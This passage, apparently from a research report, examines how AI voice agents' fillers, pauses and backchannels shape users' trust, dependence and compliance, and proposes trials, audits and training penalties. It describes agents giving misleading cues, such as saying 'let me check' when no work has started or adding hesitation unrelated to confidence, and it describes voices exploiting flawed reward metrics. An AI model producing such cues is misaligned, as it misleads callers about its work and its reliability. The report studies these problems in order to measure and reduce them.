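OpenAI does not make clear whether either test graded how the reply sounded. For the real prompts, OpenAI transcribed the users' audio, generated the model's response and evaluated that response for safety. It does not say whether the model received the audio or only the transcript. In the synthetic test, the model did receive audio, but OpenAI does not say whether the graders listened to the reply or read it.

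An addendum to the GPT-5 system card says that OpenAI tests its text models by having language models check whether a reply contains content that its policy on emotional reliance disallows. If OpenAI tested GPT-Live in the same way, the graders judged the words of its replies and not how they sounded.

Suppose a lonely user tells ChatGPT late at night that nobody else listens, and the voice replies, "I'm glad you told me. Is there a friend you could ring tomorrow?" The reply suggests turning to other people, but a sigh and a long, tender pause before "friend" might strengthen the attachment that the words discourage. A grader with only the transcript would give the reply the same score with or without the sigh and pause. A transcript might include an "mhmm", but it wouldn't show how warmly it was spoken.

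Testers inside and outside OpenAI also tried to provoke bad behaviour from the models, a practice called red teaming. They tested for risks including emotional reliance, scams and manipulation, and OpenAI made emotional reliance one of its priorities after the early rounds. People who talk to a model can notice a manipulative tone that wouldn't be visible in a transcript. But OpenAI published no scores from this work, only its conclusion that the safeguards were robust in later rounds.

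Dependence also develops over weeks, which neither a score for a single response nor a ten-minute conversation can measure. At the launch, OpenAI announced longer-term measurement of users' emotional reliance.

### A trial of an engaging voice

OpenAI had already taken part in a longer experiment with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed, while others talked to either a neutral voice or an engaging one. The researchers studied effects including loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

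Participants found the engaging voice more empathetic than the neutral one, and it sounded happier. They tended to make small talk with it and used the neutral voice mainly for purposes such as seeking advice. But they did not necessarily respond to the engaging voice with matching emotion. Participants who typed had more emotional exchanges with the chatbot and disclosed more about themselves than those who spoke to either voice. They also had worse outcomes than voice users after the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot.

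People opened up more in text than in voice, contrary to the common assumption that they disclose more through a more human channel. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* suggests this may be because people reading text can imagine whatever voice or personality suits them. They may also have felt freer typing about private matters than talking about them where someone could overhear.

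The neutral voice had the worst results among heavy users. People who spent more time with it each day showed more problematic use and socialised less. This is harder to interpret than a simple comparison of the groups, because the researchers assigned the voice but participants decided how long to talk. Someone who was already withdrawing from friends might have talked to the chatbot for longer, whatever it sounded like. Adjusting for time spent talking has a related weakness, since the voice itself may affect how long people talk.

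The trial also does not isolate the effect of vocal cues. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, prints the instructions that created the two voices. The engaging voice had to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", express its feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. The neutral voice had to be formal, efficient and emotionally distant, whatever the user felt. These instructions change what the chatbot says at least as much as how it sounds, and neither set mentions fillers or breathing. Both voices ran on Advanced Voice Mode, so the trial could not test backchannels.

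The trial therefore gives some reason to doubt that a warm voice necessarily makes people disclose more to a chatbot or depend on it more. It was not designed to test whether people accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers. Nobody has published a similar trial of GPT-Live.

### A hundred fillers in twenty minutes

In TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice*, the technology journalist Becca Caddy counted more than 100 filler words and conversational noises in about 20 minutes with several voices. Caddy at first found that they made the software seem broken, and after three long "hmmm"s in a row could not concentrate on anything else it said.

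In about five minutes, a cheerful voice called Maple said "hmmm" 20 times, drew out its "yeah"s and ended many phrases on a rising pitch. Vale, a British voice, said "hmmm" less but often said "ohhh yeah" and "suuure". Arbor made far fewer of these sounds but paused in odd places.

Caddy counted a hundred noises in 20 minutes, or five a minute. If ChatGPT spoke for half of that time at 150 words a minute, it made nearly seven per 100 words, far more than Conrad and colleagues' most successful interviewers. The comparison is loose because Caddy also counted sounds such as "oooh" and "yeah, totally", which express interest rather than hesitation.

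To keep the test going, Caddy started describing the coming week and its priorities, then slipped from issuing prompts into something closer to conversation and eventually became more open. Caddy still disliked the voices at the end and never believed a person was there. If the fillers caused the change in how Caddy talked, a listener's rating of the voice would have been a poor guide to its influence.

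This is one person's account, and that person was listening for fillers from the start. Talking about one's own plans for twenty minutes might relax anyone, even without fillers, and GPT-Live's better turn-taking could have had the same effect. A fair test would give other people the same model and topic with the fillers switched off. Reactions to the voice also vary. The software developer Simon Willison, who had used it for a few weeks before launch, found it "very impressive" (Willison (2026)).

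### What developers can set

Since 10 September 2026, developers have been able to build GPT-Live-1 into their own products, including telephone agents that take restaurant bookings or handle customer support. Developers control the model's tone, pace and style with a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, so these agents may sound very different from ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* recommends a template with a separate heading for backchannels. A developer can ask for none, a moderate number or "very frequent" ones. One sample prompt, for a coach listening to someone describe a hard workout, specifies roughly eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute, or about one every three seconds.

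Another sample, for a tutor listening to a learner explain a fractions problem, calls for only an occasional quiet "mm-hm" and for listening cues that don't suggest whether the answer is correct. Neutral cues matter for calibrated trust because a learner who has just added two denominators may hear a warm "mm-hm" as approval and repeat the mistake in the next problem. Similarly, a caller who misstates the terms of a refund could take an agent's encouraging murmur as confirmation.

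The guide has no equivalent heading for "um". The closest instruction is a request for "little thinking pauses" in a sample for a brainstorming partner, while a sample for a formal register includes an instruction to leave filler out. Some descriptions for designing a new voice include natural breaths, and one includes a warning against repeated rising endings. A developer who wants more or fewer "um"s has to request this in plain words and listen to the result. OpenAI cautions that exact wording and behaviour can vary.

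Pace is easier to describe. In one sample instruction, the voice is told to speak at about half its usual speed by lengthening syllables rather than inserting long silences. Long silences might lead a listener to mistake slow speech for uncertainty, since a four-second silence made Bellinghausen and colleagues' robot sound unsure of its answer. But instructing a model controls pace less exactly than researchers can in the laboratory, and slowing the speech may also change other features of the delivery.

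OpenAI tells developers that when GPT-Live says "I'm checking that", the phrase does not confirm that any work has started. The caller can't know this and will probably wait, trusting that a search is under way. OpenAI's guide advises developers to make GPT-Live hold back a price or a booking confirmation until the larger model returns a result. Developers can also choose whether the agent goes quiet after "Okay, looking it up" or gives short updates. OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide*, written for another line of its voice models, recommends brief opening remarks to avoid both awkward silence and unnecessary filler.

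### More hesitation from rival voices

Some competitors encourage hesitation more openly. In its *Prompting guide*, Phonic tells developers that disfluencies can make a conversation sound much more natural, and says it has trained its model to produce them. The guide's sample prompt includes an instruction to "simulate real human speech" with occasional filler words.

KugelAudio, another seller of synthetic voices, gives developers instructions to paste into a prompt. Under these instructions, the agent should use two to four fillers per turn, chosen from "um", "uh", "well", "so" and "you know", and should correct itself now and then. If a turn comes out perfectly polished, the agent should add a filler and try again. If the caller's last three turns average fewer than eight words, it should use only one filler per turn. The fillers vary by role, so an executive assistant might say "let me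 pull that up" instead of "um".

Two to four fillers in a 30-word turn is about seven to 13 per 100 words. KugelAudio also recommends placing fillers in the middle of a sentence, as in "the next slot is, uh, Thursday at three". In Kirkland and colleagues' experiment, a synthetic speaker sounded least confident with fillers in that position.

Here the agent says "uh" just before the fact the caller needs, whether or not the slot is certain. A caller who hears doubt may ask the agent to repeat the time, which takes a few seconds. The bigger problem is that the agent would sound the same if it really had misread the calendar.

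### Watermarks and later changes

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced that supported audio from GPT-Live now carries a watermark called SynthID. It covers speech from ChatGPT Voice and developers' products, and anyone can check a supported file with OpenAI's public tool. A newspaper could use the tool to learn that the speech in a suspicious recording came from OpenAI's software.

However, someone on a phone call has no file to check. A missing watermark also doesn't prove that the speaker is human, because the audio may come from software that doesn't add one.

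ChatGPT offers only preset voices and has safeguards against copying a real person's voice. Developers can also create a custom voice from a recording for their own products, but they have to ask OpenAI whether they are eligible.

In September, OpenAI connected ChatGPT Voice to its newer GPT-6 models and to plugins for email, calendars and the workplace messaging service Slack (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*). This makes misplaced trust more harmful, because users can now ask what a client's email said and act on the answer. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a separate system card for a later version, GPT-Live-1.1, so the July scores for emotional reliance may not describe the current voice.

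Users will soon have less choice over conversation style. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will remove the Advanced and Standard voices from ChatGPT's settings and move the people who chose them to GPT-Live, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026). Video and screen sharing will keep using the Advanced voice for now. Users who find the "hmmm"s distracting can try a calmer voice such as Arbor, ask ChatGPT to stay quiet while they talk, or type instead.

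## How to measure the effect of a vocal cue

Neither OpenAI's comparisons of its voices nor the experiments with hesitating agents tested whether vocal cues lead people to accept more wrong answers. To test this, researchers would have to let the agent make mistakes, change only the vocal cue, and record what listeners do with the answers. This trial is only a proposal, but researchers have already used most of its parts separately.

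### Sixteen questions and four versions of a voice

Suppose the cue is an "um" just before the main fact in an answer. Each listener asks an agent for help with 16 travel questions. The answer to eight of them is a number, such as how many minutes a train journey takes, and the answer to the other eight is one of two options, such as which of two trains arrives first. The listener gives a first answer, hears the agent's answer and then gives a final answer, which earns a small bonus if it is right. The agent is right on half the questions of each kind.

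Psychologists call this arrangement the judge-advisor framework. They used it to study human advice long before anyone applied it to AI, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran a similar study using text. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from a language model, four correct and four wrong. But they did not ask participants for their own answers first, so a participant who agreed with the model may have already thought the same.

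Each listener in the proposed trial hears one of four versions of the agent.

| Version | Before the 8 correct answers | Before the 8 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | No hesitation | No hesitation |
| Silent pause | 4 pauses | 4 pauses |
| Random "um" | 4 "um"s | 4 "um"s |
| Informative "um" | 2 "um"s | 6 "um"s |

The random "um" comes equally often before right and wrong answers, so it can only make listeners more or less willing to accept answers in general. The informative "um" tests whether listeners can use hesitation when it signals a likely error. Researchers can put it in the right places because they know which answers are wrong. A real agent would have to estimate its own chance of error, and would sometimes hesitate in the wrong place.

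For each version, the researchers tell half of the listeners at the start that the speaker is an AI. They tell the other half only that "an assistant" will help them, and explain at the end that it was an AI.

### Weight of advice

For questions with a numerical answer, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

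If a listener guesses that a journey takes 40 minutes, hears the agent say 60 and settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. Someone who ignores the agent scores 0, and someone who adopts its answer scores 1. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis (2026), *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, prints this fraction upside down, which would make the score of someone who ignores the advice infinite.)

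*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way from their own first estimate to the adviser's when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. Apparent quality therefore shifted the weight of advice by about 16 percentage points, so even a five-point change from an "um" would be substantial.

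The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. A listener who guesses 58, hears 60 and settles on 55 scores −1.5, and one whose guess matches the advice has no score. Researchers therefore have to decide which answers to drop and how to average the rest, and those decisions can change the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 people made forecasts for a city with advice from what they were told was the city's AI system, a personal AI or a human expert. When the researchers dropped answers where the first estimate was less than five units from the advice, limited each score to between 0 and 1 and averaged by person, the advice attributed to a human expert had the most influence.

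| Adviser | Average of each person's weight | One weight fitted to all forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Fitting a single weight to all the forecasts ranked the city's AI first. That method counts each forecast in proportion to the square of the gap between the first estimate and the advice, so a few large disagreements can largely determine the result. The fitted weights were also imprecise, so neither ranking is secure. Researchers testing an "um" should publish their method before they collect data. Otherwise, they could choose whichever average makes the cue look more important.

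### Following right and wrong advice

A high weight of advice is good only if the advice is right, so the trial has to report it separately for correct and wrong answers. The questions with two options make the distinction easier to see. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice. The researchers therefore count only disagreements:

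*F*(right) = switches to the agent's answer / disagreements in which the agent was right

*F*(wrong) = switches to the agent's answer / disagreements in which the agent was wrong

A listener with calibrated trust has a high *F*(right) and a low *F*(wrong), and the difference measures how well the listener tells good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis found equivalent measures in about ten of the 22 studies they reviewed. They conclude that trust ratings don't measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, since someone can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

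Asking listeners for a first answer makes them think about the question before the agent speaks, whereas a caller who wants a train time usually has no estimate of their own. An extra group that hears the agent without answering first would show whether the first answer changes the effect of the "um".

Listeners should also be able to look up the correct answer if they wait 20 seconds, because a trial that records only agreement can miss a change in how often people check what they are told. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people who saw how uncertain the model was about each step of its reasoning made fewer web searches and clicked fewer links, but agreed with it no more often.

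Compliance needs a request that costs something. At the end of the call, the agent asks the listener to stay for five more minutes, unpaid, to answer extra questions:

compliance = listeners who stay for the five minutes / listeners who hear the request

The researchers count how many people stay rather than how many say yes, because borrowers in the Chinese debt-collection experiment often broke promises they had made to an AI. In the versions with hesitation, the request contains the same "um" or pause as the agent's answers. The agent asks each person only once, since a first request would affect the response to a second.

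Listeners rate the agent's honesty and competence before and after the call, as in the Dublin naming game. To measure trust itself, they also choose how much of their bonus to bet on the agent's next answer before hearing it, much as players in the investment game risked money on a partner.

### A cue that raises trust and a cue that helps

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how one cue could make people trust an agent more without helping anyone, while another could help listeners but make them trust the agent slightly less.

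| Invented result | Fluent voice | Cue that only raises trust | Cue that improves calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Switch to correct advice | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Switch to wrong advice | 40% | 50% | 26% |
| Final answers correct | 60% | 60% | 68% |
| Comply with the request | 40% | 45% | 40% |

The final answers cover only disagreements, and the agent is right in half of them. With the fluent voice, listeners accept 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so they end up correct in 60% of cases either way. The cue in the middle column makes them ten percentage points more likely to accept any advice, which raises their accuracy by ten points when the agent is right and lowers it by ten when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy stays at 60%, but a developer who looked only at the ratings would choose this cue.

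With the cue in the last column, listeners accept much less of the wrong advice and slightly more of the correct advice. Their rating of the agent falls by a tenth of a point, but their final answers improve by eight points.

The results of Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment were close to the middle column. Some participants saw the model's answer with its most uncertain words highlighted. They agreed with the model more often than participants who saw plain text did, both when it was right (89% against 83%) and when it was wrong (57% against 52%). About 65% of final answers were correct in each group. The highlighting was meant to warn people about weak points in the answer, so a cue's effect can't be inferred from its purpose.

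### How many listeners the trial needs

Suppose 40% of listeners comply with the fluent agent and 45% with the hesitant one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two compliance rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if the cue had no effect, the trial would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.40 and 0.45, this gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,530 people per group.

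Four versions of the agent would therefore need about 6,120 people. Paying each person for half an hour would cost about $37,000 at the $12 an hour that Villavicencio and colleagues paid. They also excluded 30% of their recruits, mostly for failing eligibility or attention checks. At a similar exclusion rate, the study would need to recruit about 8,700 people.

The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on the size of the expected effect. Detecting a rise in compliance from 40% to 60% takes about 95 people per group, while detecting a rise from 40% to 42% takes nearly 9,500. A trial with 28 people per group, about the size of the Dublin game, would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if compliance went from 40% to about 75%. Villavicencio and colleagues planned for a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 57%, and 48 people per group were enough because each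 answered eight questions.

Collecting several answers from each person also reduces the number of people needed here. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, as Villavicencio and colleagues assumed, eight answers give as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.2), or 3.3, independent ones. The trial would then need about 460 people per group, each with eight usable disagreements, to detect a five-point change in how often listeners switch. Repeated answers can't reduce the sample needed to measure compliance, because each person can show it only once.

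Testing whether disclosure changes a cue's effect requires a large sample. Suppose the "um" raises compliance by five percentage points when listeners don't know the speaker is an AI and has no effect when they do. Detecting that difference takes about 3,040 people in each of the four combinations of cue and disclosure, or about 12,000 in total for a single cue. With 1,530 people per version, a result of "no significant difference" after disclosure would mean little.

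### Ruling out other explanations

An "um" takes time, and the delay may have an effect even without the sound. To separate the two, researchers record each answer once with the "um", replace the "um" with silence of the same length for the silent version, and cut out the silence for the fluent version. The remaining words are identical in all three recordings. A few people outside the trial should check that the edits are inaudible, since a click in the middle of an answer might also lower trust.

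The trial also needs several voices, as Girard and colleagues recommend. Jacka and colleagues used one male voice in the Dublin game, so the advantage of hesitation there might disappear with another speaker. Suppose the true effect of an "um" on compliance varies between voices with a standard deviation of four points. An estimate from one voice would typically miss the average effect by about four points, even with a million listeners. Averaging over 16 voices would reduce this error to 4 / √16, or one point.

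The analysis therefore treats voices as random effects, that is, as a sample from all the voices a developer might use. For each disagreement, a suitable model is

log odds of switching = *a* + *b* × cue + *c* × wrong + *d* × cue × wrong + listener + voice + question

where "cue" and "wrong" are 1 or 0, and the last three terms allow for gullible listeners, persuasive voices and hard questions. The number *b* is the cue's effect when the agent is right, and *d* is the extra effect when it is wrong. A cue that improves calibration has a negative *d*, whereas one that makes listeners accept everything has a positive *b* and a *d* near zero. The model should also let *b* and *d* vary from voice to voice. To study disclosure, the researchers would add a term for being told about the AI and let it interact with the cue.

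Listeners may not notice a single "um", so at the end of the call the researchers ask whether anything about the agent's speech stood out, then whether the agent hesitated, and then whether the speaker was a person or a machine. Asking earlier would draw attention to the cue. The researchers should still include everyone in the analysis, because people who notice hesitation probably differ from those who don't. It would be an important result if the "um" changed the answers of people who could not remember it.

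A single call also can't show how people respond once they know the agent. Raees and Papangelis found that most research measures reliance in one-off interactions. The trial could bring the same listeners back once a week for a month and tell half of them after each call which answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which an assistant with a record of helpful advice was more persuasive than an unhelpful one only when people learned the correct answers. Listeners probably need such feedback to learn whether the agent's "um" is informative or random.

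The trial would have to be repeated in other languages with sounds that native speakers use. Soltani and Boulianne (2026) note in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* that the French hesitations "euh" and "ben" do not map directly onto English. Listeners' experience with AI may also matter. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the people most familiar with AI correctly told human from machine speakers 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. The trial should also include enough older people, autistic people and people listening in a second language to compare the groups.

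### Auditing the agent

The trial measures how listeners respond to an "um" that researchers have placed. A second set of measurements is needed to find out when a real agent says it, starting with the rate:

cues per 100 words = 100 × number of cues / words the agent speaks

Backchannel rates need a different denominator, such as minutes of the caller's speech. People should check at least a sample of the recordings by ear. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) warns that filler counts from automatic transcripts may be unreliable. The transcripts also don't capture pitch or pace.

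Researchers should count the fillers a voice agent produces rather than rely on the developer's settings. In *Prompts versus Rules*, Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) audited the AI systems that play the customer in tests of voice agents. Without instructions to hesitate, three language models wrote almost no fillers. Asking for fillers in "most sentences" produced hardly more than asking for them in "roughly half", and the same prompt led to about twice as many in one model as in another. The models also put fillers in odd places. GPT-4o mini placed about two-thirds of them on the first word of a turn and then spoke fluently. An audit should record position as well as rate, because a filler in mid-sentence makes the speaker sound less sure than one at the start of a turn.

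Wang and colleagues recommend a program that inserts hesitations at random with a set probability. This controls the rate well and may suit a simulated customer, but an agent that gives advice would say "um" at random, as in the trial.

To test whether an agent hesitates more often before wrong answers, the auditors ask it questions with known answers and compare the error rates of answers with and without an "um". Suppose it gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and says "um" before 60 of the wrong answers and 80 of the correct ones. Its error rate is then 43% with an "um" (60 of 140 answers) and 16% without (140 of 860), so callers have good reason to check the hesitant answers. If the agent had said "um" before 20% of both the wrong and the correct answers, the error rate would be 20% either way, and the "um" would not help callers spot errors. The auditors should compare answers of similar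 length, since long answers have more room for both fillers and mistakes.

Some researchers already try to make hesitation in a language model's text match the model's confidence. One prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025) lets a model write "uh" only when the word reflects its actual uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) tests whether hedging phrases convey a model's confidence, and names intonation, pitch and hesitation as signals that speech could add. An agent like GPT-Live may say "hmm" before the larger model has an answer, so its hesitation could correlate with how long the answer takes, but hardly with whether the answer is wrong.

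Auditors can test whether an agent's fillers cover real waits by adding a random delay of zero, two or four seconds to its searches. If they do, the fillers should become more common as the delay grows. An agent that says "let me check" just as often when it has nothing to look up gives a false impression of work.

The auditors also need to vary the stakes. They have the agent make the same request many times, changing only the amount, asking sometimes for a £5 deposit and sometimes for £500. If its fillers or warmth increase with the amount, they may be making callers less cautious about the requests that need the most thought, which the trial could then test.

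### What benchmarks of human-like speech leave out

Developers already score speech models on how human they sound, but adding hesitations could raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another. Li and colleagues had 397 people judge whether speakers in short conversations were human. The nine AI systems, all from 2025 or earlier, passed as human in 7% to 31% of judgements, and Li and colleagues listed the absence of "um" and breath sounds among the reasons. By contrast, the top mark in *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) requires pace and pauses "indistinguishable from human speech" but no stutters, and slight stammering or repetition lowers the score.

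Li and colleagues also removed conversations in which the system revealed that it was an AI. That makes sense in a test of whether a system can pass as human, but it would have excluded an agent that followed the EU's disclosure rule.

Most benchmarks do little to measure how the model's own speech sounds. *ParaS2S* (2025) lists ten earlier benchmarks for spoken dialogue, only one of which evaluated the style of the output. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) does cover disfluency, but it tests whether 22 models can cope with it in the user's speech.

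Full-Duplex-Bench, a widely used series of tests, scores timing. Its first version measures how often a model gives backchannels, how closely their timing matches people's, how quickly the model replies and whether it stays quiet when the user pauses. It scores more frequent backchannels as better, and developers report their results that way. For example, *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) presents a model with the highest backchannel frequency among the open-source systems it compares, although a rival's backchannels were closer to human timing.

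Soltani and Boulianne tested these scores on recorded conversations between people, who sometimes scored worse than AI systems. In telephone calls between French Canadians, speakers took about 1.6 seconds to respond to an interruption, while one AI model took 0.35 seconds and so scored better. In a set of hotel-booking calls, the benchmark's AI judge rated the human operators' replies to interruptions 2.8 out of five and a simple French voice agent's 3.5. Soltani and Boulianne conclude that optimising the scores can make a conversation less natural.

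None of these benchmarks measures whether a listener accepts a wrong answer or agrees to a request. They also don't score a model higher for hesitating when it is likely to be wrong than for hesitating at random.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides most of what is needed to fill part of this gap. It scores voice agents on whether they complete tasks that require software tools. The best of six systems completed 60% of the tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmark also reports how often the agent uses fillers. Comparing filler rates in failed and successful tasks would be a first test of whether an agent's "um" warns of failure, and it would need no new recordings.

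## Whether training should penalise these cues

If an audit found that an agent's "um" made callers trust it more without helping them spot its mistakes, the developer could try to train the agent to stop saying it. How well that would work depends on how the model learned to say "um" and on what else the training would change.

### Where a model's hesitations come from

Speech models trained on recordings of conversation copy the hesitations in them. A voice that Székely and colleagues trained on a podcast did so even when its transcripts left out the fillers. Developers can also add hesitation later by *fine-tuning* a model (training it further on a smaller set of examples).

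Hassan, Lison and Halvorsen (2024), in *Enhancing Naturalness in LLM-Generated Utterances through Disfluency Insertion*, fine-tuned a language model on about 32,000 utterances from American telephone calls. Each example paired the speaker's actual words with a version stripped of disfluencies, and the model learned to turn the clean version back into the original. On utterances it had not seen, it inserted too many disfluencies, averaging 7.4 compared with the human speakers' 4.2.

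A text-to-speech system then voiced some of the model's output, including a line from a parent who was "worried about m um m um my child's perf um performance". Listeners found these conversations more spontaneous than fluent ones but slightly harder to understand. The two sets of conversations were about different subjects, so disfluency may not account for the whole difference.

Leaving the fillers in the training text has a similar effect. Wang, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on English and Japanese transcripts that kept "uh", "uh-huh" and their equivalents. The models generally produced these words more often and in greater variety afterwards. The models produced only text, so the experiment doesn't show how a speech model would pronounce the fillers.

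Hesitation can also come from preference training, in which people compare two versions of a reply and choose one. Developers often use these choices to train a *reward model*, software that predicts people's preferences. They then adjust the speech model so that its replies score higher on the reward model.

A reward model may favour fillers because its developers decided it should. *SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for spoken dialogue, built from 13,356 pairs of recordings. In 2,500 of the pairs, the same synthetic voice speaks a dialogue in written style and a rewritten version with fillers and sentence fragments. The researchers always labelled the rewritten version as better, without asking listeners. When they later played 75 pairs of various kinds to listeners, the listeners agreed with the labels 83.5% of the time.

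Lu and colleagues have not yet used this reward model to train a voice. Doing so would push the voice towards fillers, whether or not the developer's callers liked them. Replacing the reward model with a general-purpose AI judge might not help. When the researchers prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for colloquial speech, it chose the version with fillers in 98.8% of the test pairs.

Other reward models learn from recordings of people. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) trained one to score recorded human speech above generated speech. Training a voice on such scores makes it speak more like the people recorded, possibly including their pauses.

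### From a slight preference to a habit

Preference training can make a voice agent say "um" very often even if listeners only slightly prefer it. Suppose an agent says "um" in 10% of its replies. Listeners hear the same reply with and without the "um", and choose the version with it 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, which Girard and colleagues used to rank voices, the "um" adds ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, to the reply's reward.

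Most training methods also hold the model close to its original behaviour. A number usually written β sets the strength of this hold, and a smaller β lets the model change more. If training continues until it reaches the best trade-off between reward and hold, then

new odds of an "um" = old odds × e^(0.20/β)

The old odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. The table shows the share of replies with an "um" after training.

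| Strength of the hold (β) | Replies with an "um" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 86% |

Listeners' preference is the same in every row. With no hold, the agent would end up saying "um" in every reply because that version always gets a slightly higher reward, even though listeners preferred the reply without it in 45% of comparisons.

The listeners also judged one reply at a time and never heard a whole call at the higher rate. Dinkar and colleagues cite evidence that people notice fillers more when a speaker overuses or misplaces them. A developer could correct for overuse by collecting new comparisons as the voice changes. Once listeners began to choose the fluent version, further training would reduce the filler rate.

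Training can also remove hesitation, by the same arithmetic. If listeners chose the fluent version 55% of the time, training with a β of 0.1 would cut the rate of hesitation from 10% to 1.5%. Training may be more likely to reduce pauses than to increase them, since Girard and colleagues' listeners favoured agents that paused less between clauses, although that experiment did not test "um".

Preferences about backchannels can be stronger. In *Constructing Dynamic Conversations with Neural Back-channel Generation and Voice-line Scheduling* (2026), 20 listeners preferred one model's backchannels to another's in 67.5% of comparisons. They were judging timing, so the result doesn't show whether they wanted an agent to say "mhmm" at all. But a preference that strong, rewarded with a β of 0.1, would multiply the odds of the favoured behaviour by about 1,500.

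### Rewards with side effects

Training a voice on one measurable quality can spoil others. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean call-centre voice with a reward based largely on how accurately software could transcribe it. The share of wrongly transcribed characters fell from 2.9% to 2.2%, but the voice became almost monotone.

Twenty-seven listeners compared this voice with others in pairs, and the researchers converted their votes into chess-style Elo ratings. The rating dropped from 1,150 to 754, which on the chess scale means listeners would choose the original voice about nine times out of ten. *EmphTTS* (2026) addresses the same flattening by adding a reward for emphasis.

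Shin and colleagues then trained the original voice on people's choices instead, using 200 new pairs in each round. Its rating was 1,097 after the first round, 1,190 after the second and 1,064 after the third. All three versions rated far higher than the monotone voice. Only the second rated higher than the original, and 596 votes across nine systems are too few to confirm such a small difference.

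Two hundred comparisons are also too few to detect a slight preference reliably. If listeners truly favour an "um" 55% of the time, there is about a 7% chance that most of the 200 choices will go against it. Training on those choices would then penalise the "um" even though listeners prefer it.

A reward can also add unwanted noises. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice trained to score well with software that recognises emotion. The voice produced mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts of air in sounds such as "p"), which the software misclassified as emotion. Twenty listeners rated it slightly more emotional than a voice trained without the reward (3.65 out of five against 3.52), but less natural (3.61 against 3.72). Both gaps are about the same size as the margins of error, so neither is certain. When the researchers made the software less prone to such errors,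 partly by training it on blended recordings, the voice scored higher on both qualities (3.78 and 3.81).

*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme failure. The researchers trained a voice using ratings from SCOREQ, a program that scores speech quality, as the reward. The voice earned nearly perfect SCOREQ scores as its speech degenerated into padding, and a separate naturalness score fell from 4.51 to 1.26. Holding the model close to its original behaviour did not prevent this. But when the researchers rewarded an equal mix of transcription accuracy and two other quality scores, listeners rated the voice about as highly as before.

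Training on quality scores may discourage hesitation even if the developer doesn't intend it. When Asonitis and colleagues inserted pauses into clean recordings, the scoring programs gave the untouched version a higher score 93% to 95% of the time.

Two other systems address similar side effects of training. *WavAlign* (2026) is a training method meant to stop a spoken dialogue model's sound from drifting during preference training. *HPRO* (2026) separates emotional style from content because rewarding emotion can degrade the content. None of these experiments penalised fillers, but they give developers good reason to check the whole voice after penalising one cue.

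### Two penalties compared

The simplest penalty subtracts something from the reward whenever the agent uses too many fillers:

reward = listeners' score − λ × max(0, *f* − *f*₀)

Here *f* is the number of fillers per 100 words, *f*₀ is the rate the developer allows, and λ is the penalty for each filler above that rate. The penalty is zero at or below the allowed rate.

A conditional penalty applies only to fillers that misrepresent the model:

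reward = listeners' score − λ × *m*

where *m* is the number of misleading fillers per 100 words. A filler is misleading if the agent has no doubt about its answer and no delay to cover.

Suppose listeners give a fluent reply a score of 1 and add 0.1 for each filler per 100 words. The developer sets λ at 0.3 and allows one filler per 100 words. For simplicity, suppose there are no delays and the agent can use only the three filler rates in the table.

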